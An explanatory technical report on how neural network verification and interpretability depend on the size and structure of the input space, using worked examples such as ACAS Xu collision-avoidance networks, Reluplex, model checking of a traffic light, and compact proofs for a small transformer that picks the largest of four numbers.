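# How interpretability and verification depend on the structure of the input space

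## What a safety guarantee assumes about the inputs

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Two fields of research try to establish what such a program will do. Formal verification proves that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set, where the specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Interpretability researchers look inside the network for parts that a person can understand, to find reasons to expect good or bad behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. Both fields depend heavily on the input space, the set of all inputs that the system could receive. An aircraft controller that takes five numbers has a very different input space from a language model that takes any text, and a method that answers every question about the controller may be useless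 for the language model.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces program verification back to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right number. Turing could compare the routine with a mathematical definition of the factorial, but nobody has a comparable definition of a picture of a cat. Researchers therefore verify narrower properties of neural networks, such as that a slightly brighter photograph keeps its label or that a robot never steers towards an obstacle.

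### The form of a guarantee

Nearly every guarantee in this field has the same form:

For every x in X, the output f(x) satisfies P.

Here f is the network, treated as a function from one list of numbers to another. X is the set of inputs that the guarantee covers, which may be much smaller than the input space. P is a condition that each output either meets or fails. Albarghouthi calls the condition on the inputs the precondition and the condition on the outputs the postcondition. An input in X whose output fails P is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the guarantee. In a toy example from Albarghouthi's book, f adds 1 to its input, X contains all numbers up to 0.1, and P requires the result to be at most 1. The guarantee is false because the input 0.1 gives 1.1. With the same f and P, the guarantee is true if X contains only numbers up to 0.

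The networks themselves are simple in their parts. A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes each sum through a simple function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z): it turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others alone. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with three ReLU units that computes the larger of two numbers exactly:

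max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

For the inputs 3 and 5, the units produce 0, 5 and 0, and the answer is 5. Bollig also gives a network of the same shape with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, which look more like the result of training. This network returns 3.049 for 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, but it returns 92.79 for 4 and 93, which is off by 0.21. Someone who tried only the first two pairs might wrongly conclude that it always finds the larger number to within 0.1.

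The conclusion holds on a smaller X, where both inputs lie between 1 and 10. With Bollig's weights, two of the three units always receive positive sums there, so their ReLUs change nothing, and the remaining unit switches on only when x₁ is larger than x₂. When x₁ is larger, the error is 0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂. When x₂ is larger, it is 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂. Both expressions stay between −0.006 and 0.063 over the whole square, which proves the guarantee for the infinitely many pairs in it. The guarantee fails a little way outside the square, where the network returns 10.85 for the inputs 10 and 0.

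### Proofs, bounds and features

This small calculation is formal verification by hand. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) contrasts formal verification with testing, which covers only the inputs that someone tries. Automatic verifiers usually search for a counterexample and prove the property by showing that none exists. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous system, while an incomplete one leaves some questions open. Completeness also takes a lot of computation, because complete verifiers split a hard problem into cases, such as one with a given ReLU on and one with it off, and in the worst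 case the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of units.

Abstract interpretation gives up completeness in exchange for speed. It computes with whole sets of values, enlarged to simple shapes such as intervals, so that the result contains every possible output. For Bollig's exact maximum network with both inputs between 1 and 10, interval arithmetic places the output between 1 and 19, because it ignores the fact that x₁ − x₂ and x₂ cannot both be at their largest. The true range is 1 to 10. The method can therefore prove that the output never exceeds 20, but it has to return "unknown" for a limit of 12, although that property is also true. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) likewise describes proofs that come much faster but leave some correct properties unproved.

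The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, belongs to interpretability, and it proves nothing by itself. It is a small second network that works on the activations of a larger one, meaning the numbers that the larger network's units produce on a given input. The SAE rewrites these activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned list, where a feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, use a formula that amounts to this:

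activation ≈ bias + (strength of feature 1 × direction of feature 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction of feature 2) + …

An encoder, which is a layer of ReLU units, computes the strengths, and a decoder multiplies each strength by its direction and adds the results. Training rewards a close match with the original activations and penalises the sum of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero. The list of strengths can be far longer than the activation vector, provided that only a small number of entries are nonzero at once (*Position*, 2025). Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 units into lists of between 512 and 131,072 features, after training on 8 billion activation samples. The encoder and decoder in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still have essentially this form.

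Bricken and colleagues point out that the volume of a model's internal space grows exponentially with the size of the model, and they see no way to understand or enumerate such a space without splitting it into parts that can be understood separately. Single units are poor candidates for these parts, since one unit in their small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE is thus an attempt to find separate, meaningful variables inside the network when the raw input has none. Researchers dispute whether the features it finds are real parts of the computation. The SAE also reconstructs activations only approximately and is trained on a sample of them, so it provides no guarantee that holds for every input.

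### Checking every state of a small system

Verification had its first large successes on hardware and communication protocols, where engineers already have separate, meaningful variables. The main method there is model checking, which Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) describe in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*. A model checker exhaustively searches the states of a finite-state system to determine whether the system meets a specification. If it doesn't, most checkers return the sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

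For example, three on/off variables can describe a crossing with two traffic lights: whether the north–south light is green, whether the east–west light is green, and whose turn it is. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The controller starts with both lights red and the turn with north–south, then follows two rules. If both lights are red, the light whose turn it is becomes green. If one light is green, it becomes red and the turn passes to the other road. The safety property is that the two lights are never green together.

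| North–south | East–west | Turn | Safe? | Does the controller reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | north–south | yes | yes (start) |
| green | red | north–south | yes | yes |
| red | red | east–west | yes | yes |
| red | green | east–west | yes | yes |
| green | red | east–west | yes | no |
| red | green | north–south | yes | no |
| green | green | north–south | no | no |
| green | green | east–west | no | no |

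The controller cycles through four states, and neither unsafe state is among them, so the property holds. Suppose an engineer adds a sensor that turns the east–west light green whenever a car arrives there. The checker would then find a short path to an unsafe state. The north–south light turns green, a car arrives at the east–west light, and both lights are green.

The sensor is also a fourth variable, and it doubles the table to sixteen rows. *A Hands-on Tutorial on Model Checking* (Roveri, 1999) gives the general rule that the state space is the Cartesian product of the variables' ranges, so their sizes multiply. Brown University's *CS1950Y Lecture 17* (2018) models a similar crossing with three colours per light and a turn marker, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. A system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ states. Clarke and colleagues call this growth state explosion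 and regard it as the major problem of their field. They estimate that plain enumeration can handle up to about a million states.

Symbolic model checking can handle much larger systems because it describes a set of states by a formula and computes with the formula instead of listing the states. The unsafe set at the crossing is "north–south green and east–west green". Adding a hundred on/off variables multiplies the number of unsafe states by 2¹⁰⁰ but leaves this formula unchanged. To find which states the controller can reach, the checker starts with the formula for the starting state, adds every state reachable in one step, and repeats until no new states appear. At the crossing, the set grows from one state to four and then stops. If the final set does not overlap the unsafe set, the property holds.

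To keep the formulas compact, *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) represents them as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that branch on one variable at a time and merge branches that lead to the same outcome. The paper's example, "(a and b) or (c and d)", is true for 7 of the 16 combinations of its variables, and a diagram with four branching points captures all 7. Researchers used such diagrams to verify systems with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements passed 10¹²⁰. Burch and colleagues attribute the gain to regularity, since systems built from many similar components often have state spaces much simpler than their size suggests. The gain disappears without regularity. For example, the diagram for the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order of the variables.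 Training does not ensure that a network's weights will have any comparable regularity.

### Discrete, factored and small

The traffic light's input space has three convenient qualities that are easy to confuse. It is discrete, which means there is nothing between one possible value and the next. It is factored, which means a few separate variables describe it, each with its own meaning. It is also small enough to list. Some other systems have only one or two of these qualities.

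| Input space | Number of inputs | Discrete | Factored | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four numbers, each with 64 possible values | 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million | yes | yes | yes |
| Five physical measurements, as real numbers | infinite | no | yes | no |
| The same five, stored in 32 bits each | at most 2¹⁶⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁸ | yes | yes | no |
| A fixed album of 10,000 photographs | 10,000 | yes | no | yes |
| Texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ | yes | no | no |
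| Colour images of 32 × 32 pixels | 256³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁷³⁹⁸ | yes | no | no |

A computer that checked a million inputs per second would finish the four-number sequences in 17 seconds, but no conceivable computer could check all the texts or images. Text is discrete, since it consists of tokens (the words or word pieces that a language model reads and writes), but this does not make it easier to check. Each image consists of 3,072 colour values, and each text of 1,000 tokens. Unlike a distance or a speed, the brightness of one pixel or the identity of the 400th token has no fixed meaning of its own.

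An input space of five real numbers is among the easiest to deal with, even though it contains infinitely many combinations. Dividing each of the five axes into ten gives 10⁵ cells, which a computer can check one by one. Dividing the axes of a small colour image the same way gives 10³⁰⁷² cells. The difficulty depends on how many sets it takes to cover the inputs, and that number depends mainly on how many variables there are. Running the network on one point in each cell would still prove nothing about the rest of the cell. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes abstract interpretation as having an advantage over checks at separate values, because its bounds contain every value that can occur.

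A verifier can also make X smaller and not check the rest of the input space. It then usually checks local robustness, the property that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a fixed distance of a given input. In an example from Albarghouthi, X contains every version of one image of a handwritten digit in which none of the 784 pixels changes by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This set is infinite, but a single box covers it. The guarantee applies only to that image and its near copies.

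### Four assumptions about the inputs

Four assumptions about the inputs determine whether a guarantee can be stated, proved and relied on. This report calls them coverage, expressibility, meaningful distance and matching domain.

Coverage means that someone can enumerate the inputs or cover them with a manageable number of sets. A patient thief can try all 10,000 codes of a four-digit bicycle lock, but not all of the roughly 2 × 10²⁸ possible passphrases of twenty random letters, although both are discrete.

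The property must also be expressible, meaning that people can write it in terms of the input's variables. A smoke alarm measures particles in the air. Its owner wants it to sound for a dangerous fire and stay silent for burnt toast, but no rule about particle density alone separates the two. The problem is more serious for image classifiers. Bollig observes that anyone who could write down when a picture represents a dog would probably not need a neural network for the job. Clarke and colleagues consider expressiveness perhaps more critical than efficiency, since a fast proof of the wrong property is useless. Albarghouthi argues that specification is harder than verification. That seems right for networks that handle images or text. It is less clear for a controller with a few physical inputs, though even there writing good specifications takes an expert in the subject.

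Local robustness also needs a meaningful distance, so that nearby inputs should have the same answer. Telephone numbers don't meet this condition, since two numbers that differ in one digit reach different people. Ordinary prose doesn't always meet it either, since "The brakes are now working" and "the brakes are not working" differ by a single letter. Inputs that are far apart can also require the same answer. In Albarghouthi's pair of film reviews, "delightful" and "enjoyable" share few letters but should get the same verdict. Numbering the tokens does not help, because the numbers are arbitrary and neighbouring ones need not belong to related words.

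Finally, a matching domain means that the inputs checked are those met in use. X can be too wide. Most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, as Albarghouthi notes, so requiring two image classifiers to agree on every possible image is a very strong demand, mostly about images that will never occur in use. It is more dangerous for X to leave out inputs that do occur. Clarke and colleagues require a faithful model, one for which any property proved of the model also holds of the actual system. They report that engineers can derive such models fairly easily for hardware but do not yet know how to build equally detailed ones for hardware and software combined. For example, a traffic controller might keep a light green for as long as cars stand on its sensor. An engineer can prove that every road eventually gets its turn, assuming that drivers leave when their light is green. If a car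 breaks down at the green light, that assumption fails, and the other road waits until the car is towed away.

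## An aircraft collision-avoidance controller with five numeric inputs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks one nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft, the ownship, when to turn. Its designers computed the best advisory for millions of situations in advance and stored the results in a lookup table. The table's size, more than two gigabytes, is a problem for certified flight hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it in less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a new verifier on an early prototype of these networks, and the developers of many later verifiers have used the same prototype.

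The system has seven inputs. Two select the network: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine. Each of the 45 networks takes the remaining five inputs as numbers and passes them through six layers of 50 ReLU units. It returns a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second.

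Because each input has a physical meaning, an engineer can write a precondition as five ranges. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, the third of which concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the ownship.

| Input | Full range | Range in property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −180° to 180° | −3.4° to 3.4° |
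| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −180° to 180° | 177.6° to 180° |
| Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second | at least 980 |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second | at least 960 |

The postcondition is "the score for COC is not the minimal score", where COC means clear of conflict, so the network has to advise a turn.

A property that is easy to write can still be wrong. Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. 35 of the 36 networks tested violated this property. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, which on reflection was acceptable, so the mistake was in the specification.

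### Searching for a counterexample with Reluplex

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, has to deal with the on/off behaviour of 300 ReLUs. A network with two ReLUs shows the difficulty. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The goal is to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. Each ReLU is either on or off, which gives four cases, and y is a linear expression in each.

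| First ReLU | Second ReLU | y | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The exact range of y is 0 to 2, so the property holds. (Interval arithmetic would give only an upper limit of 4, which is too high to prove the property.) The same procedure on an ACAS Xu network would involve up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

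Reluplex avoids most of these cases by postponing them. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a list of linear equations and bounds. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Turn the property around and look for an input in X whose output violates P.
2. Give each ReLU two variables, one for the sum that enters it and one for the value that leaves it. Write the rest of the network as linear equations, and ignore the link between the two variables for the moment.
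3. Use the simplex method to bring every variable within its bounds while keeping the equations true.
4. Look for a ReLU whose two variables do not match, and repair it by changing one of them. If this pushes another variable out of bounds, return to step 3.
5. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem into one branch where it is on and one where it is off.
6. Stop when all the conditions hold, which gives a counterexample, or when every branch has ended in a contradiction, which proves the property.

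Suppose the claim is that y in the small network always stays below 1.5. The search starts with every variable at 0 and raises y to 1.5, which forces it to raise the first ReLU's output to 1.5. The sum entering that ReLU is still 0, so the next step corrects it by setting x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0.5. Now the sum entering the second ReLU is 0.5, but its output is 0. Raising this output to 0.5 makes y equal to 2, and both ReLU outputs now match their sums. The search has found a counterexample, the inputs 1 and 0.5, without splitting.

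Reluplex also tightens the bounds on its variables as it runs, which settles the original property without any splits. Neither ReLU can return more than 2, so a total above 2.5 would need more than 0.5 from each. Both would therefore have to be on, which leaves one case to check instead of four. In that case y equals 2x₁, which cannot exceed 2. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs fixed all the others.

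The worst case remains bad, because Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time. Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has a set of yes/no variables and a list of clauses, each of which names three conditions and demands that at least one of them hold. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the expression

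1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 if none does. The network adds up these expressions for all n clauses, and the total reaches n only if some assignment solves the whole puzzle. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. The construction uses one network input for each variable of the puzzle, so hard puzzles need many inputs. It does not by itself show that networks with five inputs are hard to verify.

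In practice, the 2017 runs took between minutes and days per network. The hours below are totals for the runs that finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays below a limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
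| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: some turn | 42 | proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly: some turn | 42 | proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | false | 11 |
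| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Property 7 covers the full range of all five inputs, which helps to explain why the search ran out of time. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the lookup table. The developers planned to retrain the network.

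Reluplex is sound and complete if it calculates exactly, but exact calculation is at least ten times slower, so the program uses floating-point numbers. It measures the accumulated rounding error and corrects it when it grows too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness.

### Rounding the inputs to a grid

With so few inputs, there is a way to avoid reasoning about ReLUs altogether. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, put an extra layer in front of the network that rounds each input to the nearest value on a fixed grid. The grid has 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles and 4 for each of the two speeds:

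32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points

To verify a property, a computer runs the network on every grid point that the precondition allows and checks the outputs. One point per cell is enough because the controller also rounds its inputs in flight, so all inputs in a cell produce the same output. The check is exact, and it can run on the same software as the aircraft, which removes the concern about floating-point errors.

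Jia and Rinard could not obtain the original training data, so they trained their own two networks. Running the larger one on the whole grid took 0.87 seconds on a single processor core. Checking Property 9, which covers only 60 grid points, took 0.002 seconds, while ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the inside of the network, took 171 seconds for the unrounded version. Rounding makes the controller coarser, so its advisory can jump at the edge of a cell. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because earlier simulations had shown that picking the nearest entry in the lookup table avoids collisions effectively.

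The method depends entirely on covering the input space. Adding two inputs with 41 values each would increase the running time from 0.87 seconds to about 24 minutes, and adding five would increase it to over three years. The network's size and design matter much less, because the computer only has to run the network.

### From one advisory to a whole flight

None of the ten properties rules out a collision. Property 3 requires the network to advise a turn when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, but at the speeds it covers, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 feet sideways in that time, while the usual limit for a near mid-air collision is a horizontal distance of 500 feet. A network can therefore satisfy the property in every case and still advise the turn far too late,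 so the safety of the flight depends on the advisories of the preceding minute.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore examined the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the state that the network observes next. They made several assumptions in the system's favour:

- The intruder flies straight ahead at constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed, and follows each advisory exactly and at once.
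- The sensors are perfect.

The network issues a new advisory every second, and the analysis checks for collisions at the same moments. A real system would also have to cope with pilot delay, noisy sensors and a manoeuvring intruder, so it should at least be safe under these simpler conditions.

Bak and Tran also rounded the state before each run of the network, but they searched backwards from the collisions. They divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 cells by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were changing relative altitude. For each cell, they calculated which states one second earlier could have led there under a given advisory. They ran the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states and kept only the ones where the system would have given that advisory. They repeated this step to search further back in time. If no earlier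 states remain, no flight can end in that cell. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range of the system, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

Such a path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original, unrounded networks. If the collision disappeared, they made the cells smaller and searched again. With the first, coarse grid, the search usually took less than a minute to find collisions that also happened in the original system.

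In one of them, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. The system's limited range could explain this failure, but it less easily explains another case, in which the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second and the ownship, at 114 feet per second, is already moving away from its path. Based on their starting positions and speeds, they would pass about 4,250 feet apart if neither turned. But the system orders a long series of right turns that bring the ownship back into the intruder's path, and 54 seconds after the first of them the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

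A third collision involves the meaningful-distance assumption, that similar situations have similar input values. This can fail even with five physical variables, because −180° and 180° are the same direction but are numerically as far apart as two angles can be. In a 159-second encounter with a slow intruder, the angle passes this point a few seconds before the collision, and the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider the jump in the input a strong candidate for the cause.

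Since most of the collisions involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran then limited its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (roughly 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour). They proved that the rounded system is safe in this range by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof does not extend to the unrounded networks. The range is also faster than an airliner cruises, so the matching-domain assumption fails for most unmanned aircraft. Just below the range, at 964 feet per second, the search found another collision in the original system.

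Random simulation finds some of these failures but misses the extreme ones. The developers had tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size under their own assumptions. A batch contained 17 collisions on average when both aircraft flew at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their relative altitude changed, so most of the latter batches contained none. The fastest ownship in any of those rare collisions flew at 343 feet per second, far below the 964 that the backward search found.

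Katz and colleagues had fully proved six of their ten properties for the same prototype that collides in these encounters. The proofs and the collisions are consistent because each proof covers a single run of one network, while a flight involves dozens of successive runs, often of several networks. They left for future work a proof that following the advisories avoids collisions.

### Results in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

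ACAS Xu has become a routine test for verifying single network runs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark of 186 checks based on the ten properties, each with a 116-second limit. The following year's competition included ACAS Xu again, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that a counterexample no longer counts if its input lies even slightly outside the ranges in the precondition.

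A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, covers closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 control problems. One of these is VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that advises the ownship to climb or descend. Its networks take three numbers as input, which are the intruder's relative altitude, the ownship's climb rate and the time until the aircraft meet horizontally. At the start, the intruder is about 130 feet below the ownship, which is sinking towards it at one of four rates. The ownship must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for ten seconds.

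| Initial rate of descent (feet per second) | Pilot responds moderately | Pilot responds in the least helpful way |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved safe | proved safe |
| 22.5 | proved safe | unsafe |
| 25.5 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 28.5 | unsafe | unsafe |

The tools needed less than half a second for each entry. No network could have avoided the failures at the two fastest rates, because even the strongest upward acceleration the benchmark allows, a third of gravity, could not keep the ownship out of the danger zone from every starting height. The result depends on which starting states the benchmark includes, and an engineer has to decide whether a real flight could begin in them.

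The other controllers are also small, with at most 12 inputs and a thousand units, and most of the proofs start from a narrow set of states. Even so, Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems is essentially the same as in 2025. They suspect that part of the difficulty is the repeated interaction between controller and system. The tools compute with enlarged sets of states, and each control step can enlarge the set again. A controller that balances a pole on a cart, for example, acts every 0.02 seconds, and most of the tools could not handle it. The tool CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank each range of starting values to 40% of its width.

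A spacecraft-docking problem is still unsolved, although its controller reads only two positions and two velocities. The safety rule is a speed limit that becomes stricter as the spacecraft gets closer to its target, so the rule is not linear in the inputs. Simulations suggest that the controller obeys the limit, but the tool JuliaReach could prove this only after its developers halved the range of initial velocities.

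## A small transformer that picks the largest of four numbers

The verifiers for ACAS Xu work directly on a network's weights and need no explanation of how the network works. Interpretability researchers produce such explanations, and a correct one should make a proof shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The model reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to return the largest. A compact proof uses knowledge of how a model works to prove its performance in far fewer steps than checking every input.

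Each number is one of 64 tokens, so the model has 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four because they could still run the model on every one, which gave them the exact accuracy for comparison. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, or less than 2.5% of the total. On average, the models answer 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

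### How the model finds the largest number

The model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of 32 numbers that represents it. A single attention layer then combines the four positions. It gives each position an attention score s, which depends on the token there and on the last token of the sequence, and converts the four scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of position j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄))

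Each position contributes to the output in proportion to its weight. The output is a score for each of the 64 possible answers, and the highest score wins. The model has no other layers and no ReLU units, so its calculation splits into three parts. Apart from small effects of position, each part amounts to a table with 64 rows and 64 columns:

- The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") contains the attention score for every pair of last token and attended token.
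- The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") contains what each attended token adds to the score of each answer.
- The direct path contains what the last token adds to the score of each answer without going through attention.

Gross and colleagues found that the QK circuit's attention score hardly depends on the last token and rises by about 1.24 when the attended token goes up by 1. Since exp(1.24) is about 3.4, each number gets about 3.4 times the attention weight of a number one smaller. The OV circuit copies the attended token by adding most to the score of the answer equal to it. The direct path and the order of the tokens have very little effect.

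For the sequence 12, 40, 38, 5, the model puts about 92% of the weight on 40 and almost all the rest on 38, so it answers 40. The sequence 39, 39, 40, 39 is harder because the three copies of 39 together get 47% of the weight. Copying is also unreliable for tokens below about 7, but this rarely matters because only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences consist entirely of these tokens.

### From the explanation to a proof

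The theorem has the form "the model answers at least a fraction b of all sequences correctly", which is weaker than a guarantee for every input because it allows some failures. Its proof combines a program that calculates b from the model's weights with a mathematical argument, written once by hand, that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The number of operations the program needs serves as the length of the proof. A mistaken explanation can lead to a low value of b, but not to a false theorem.

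Gross and colleagues constructed 102 such proof strategies. The table gives the average results for six of them.

| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ ≈ 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic: check only "pure" sequences | 2²⁵ ≈ 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic: also bound parts of the model separately | 2²¹ ≈ 2 million | 70.2% |
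| Sub-cubic, without regrouping sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified direct path and a careful error bound | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified direct path and a crude error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The cubic strategy is named for the amount of computation it needs, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It relies on pure sequences, which contain only the largest token, the last token and at most one other. For the sequence 10, 25, 40, 30, the program checks related pure sequences such as 10, 10, 40, 30 and 25, 25, 40, 30 instead of the sequence itself. If the model answers all the related pure sequences correctly, it must also answer the original correctly.

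The reason is a property of attention. Let gⱼ be the amount by which the token at position j favours the right answer over some wrong answer, and let d be the same amount for the direct path. The right answer beats the wrong one if the weighted average of the four g's, plus d, is positive. Multiplying by the sum of the exponentials does not change the sign and leaves one separate term for each position:

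exp(s₁)(g₁ + d) + exp(s₂)(g₂ + d) + exp(s₃)(g₃ + d) + exp(s₄)(g₄ + d) > 0

If the term for 10 is lower than the term for 25, replacing the 25 with a second 10 reduces the total. One of the two pure sequences is therefore always at least as hard as the original. To account for the small effects of position, the program assumes the worst order of the tokens. This leaves roughly 180,000 cases instead of 16.8 million, and each case takes little compute because the program calculates the tables only once. However, the accuracy it can prove is about 4.6 percentage points lower, because it counts a sequence as wrong if any of the pure sequences derived from it might fail.

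### Small errors that add up in the worst way

To reduce the computation further, the program has to avoid checking every combination of three tokens. It groups all tokens well below the maximum and uses the worst one to represent the group. It also finds the worst case for different parts of the model separately, which can combine situations that never occur together.

For example, suppose two parts of the model contribute to the lead of the right answer. With one token, the first part adds 10 and the second subtracts between 8 and 9. With another token, the first part adds nothing and the second adds between 1 and 2. The lead is at least 1 in both cases, but adding the minimum of each part gives 0 − 9 = −9. Gross and colleagues first move the average of the second part, −8.5 or 1.5, into the first part. The minimums are then 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the true minimum lead of 1. This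 regrouping raises the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

The last strategy in the table replaces the direct path with a simple pattern and allows for whatever the pattern leaves out. With a crude allowance, the program can prove the model correct on only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, even though the direct path barely affects the model's answers. This bound is vacuous, meaning too weak to exclude the outcomes that matter. A more careful allowance, which uses the fact that only differences between answer scores count, restores the proved accuracy to 63.3%.

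Gross and colleagues call this kind of error a key challenge for the whole approach. Their explanation of the QK circuit is very accurate, since its main pattern is about 620 times as large as the next one. But the QK table is a product of several matrices. If the program simplifies each matrix separately, it must allow for all the small leftovers reinforcing one another, and that allowance is orders of magnitude larger than the real error.

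Suppose an attention score is the sum of 1,024 terms, each with an unexplained error of 0.01, up or down. If the signs are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel and typically total around 0.3, well below the 1.24 difference in score between neighbouring numbers. In the worst case, the errors all have the same sign and total 10.24, enough to reverse the order of numbers eight apart. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can explain why it does not occur. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for the cancellation.

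### What the theorem needs from the inputs

Brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations for sequences of twenty numbers, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic strategy still proves an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. Unlike an extra input in Jia and Rinard's grid for ACAS Xu, an extra number here adds relatively few cases, because the model treats all positions almost alike and the proof uses this. Coverage therefore depends on what researchers know about the network as well as on the size of the input space.

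The theorem also does not depend on a meaningful distance between inputs. The sequences 39, 39, 40, 39 and 39, 39, 38, 39 are very similar but have different answers, and the proof covers both.

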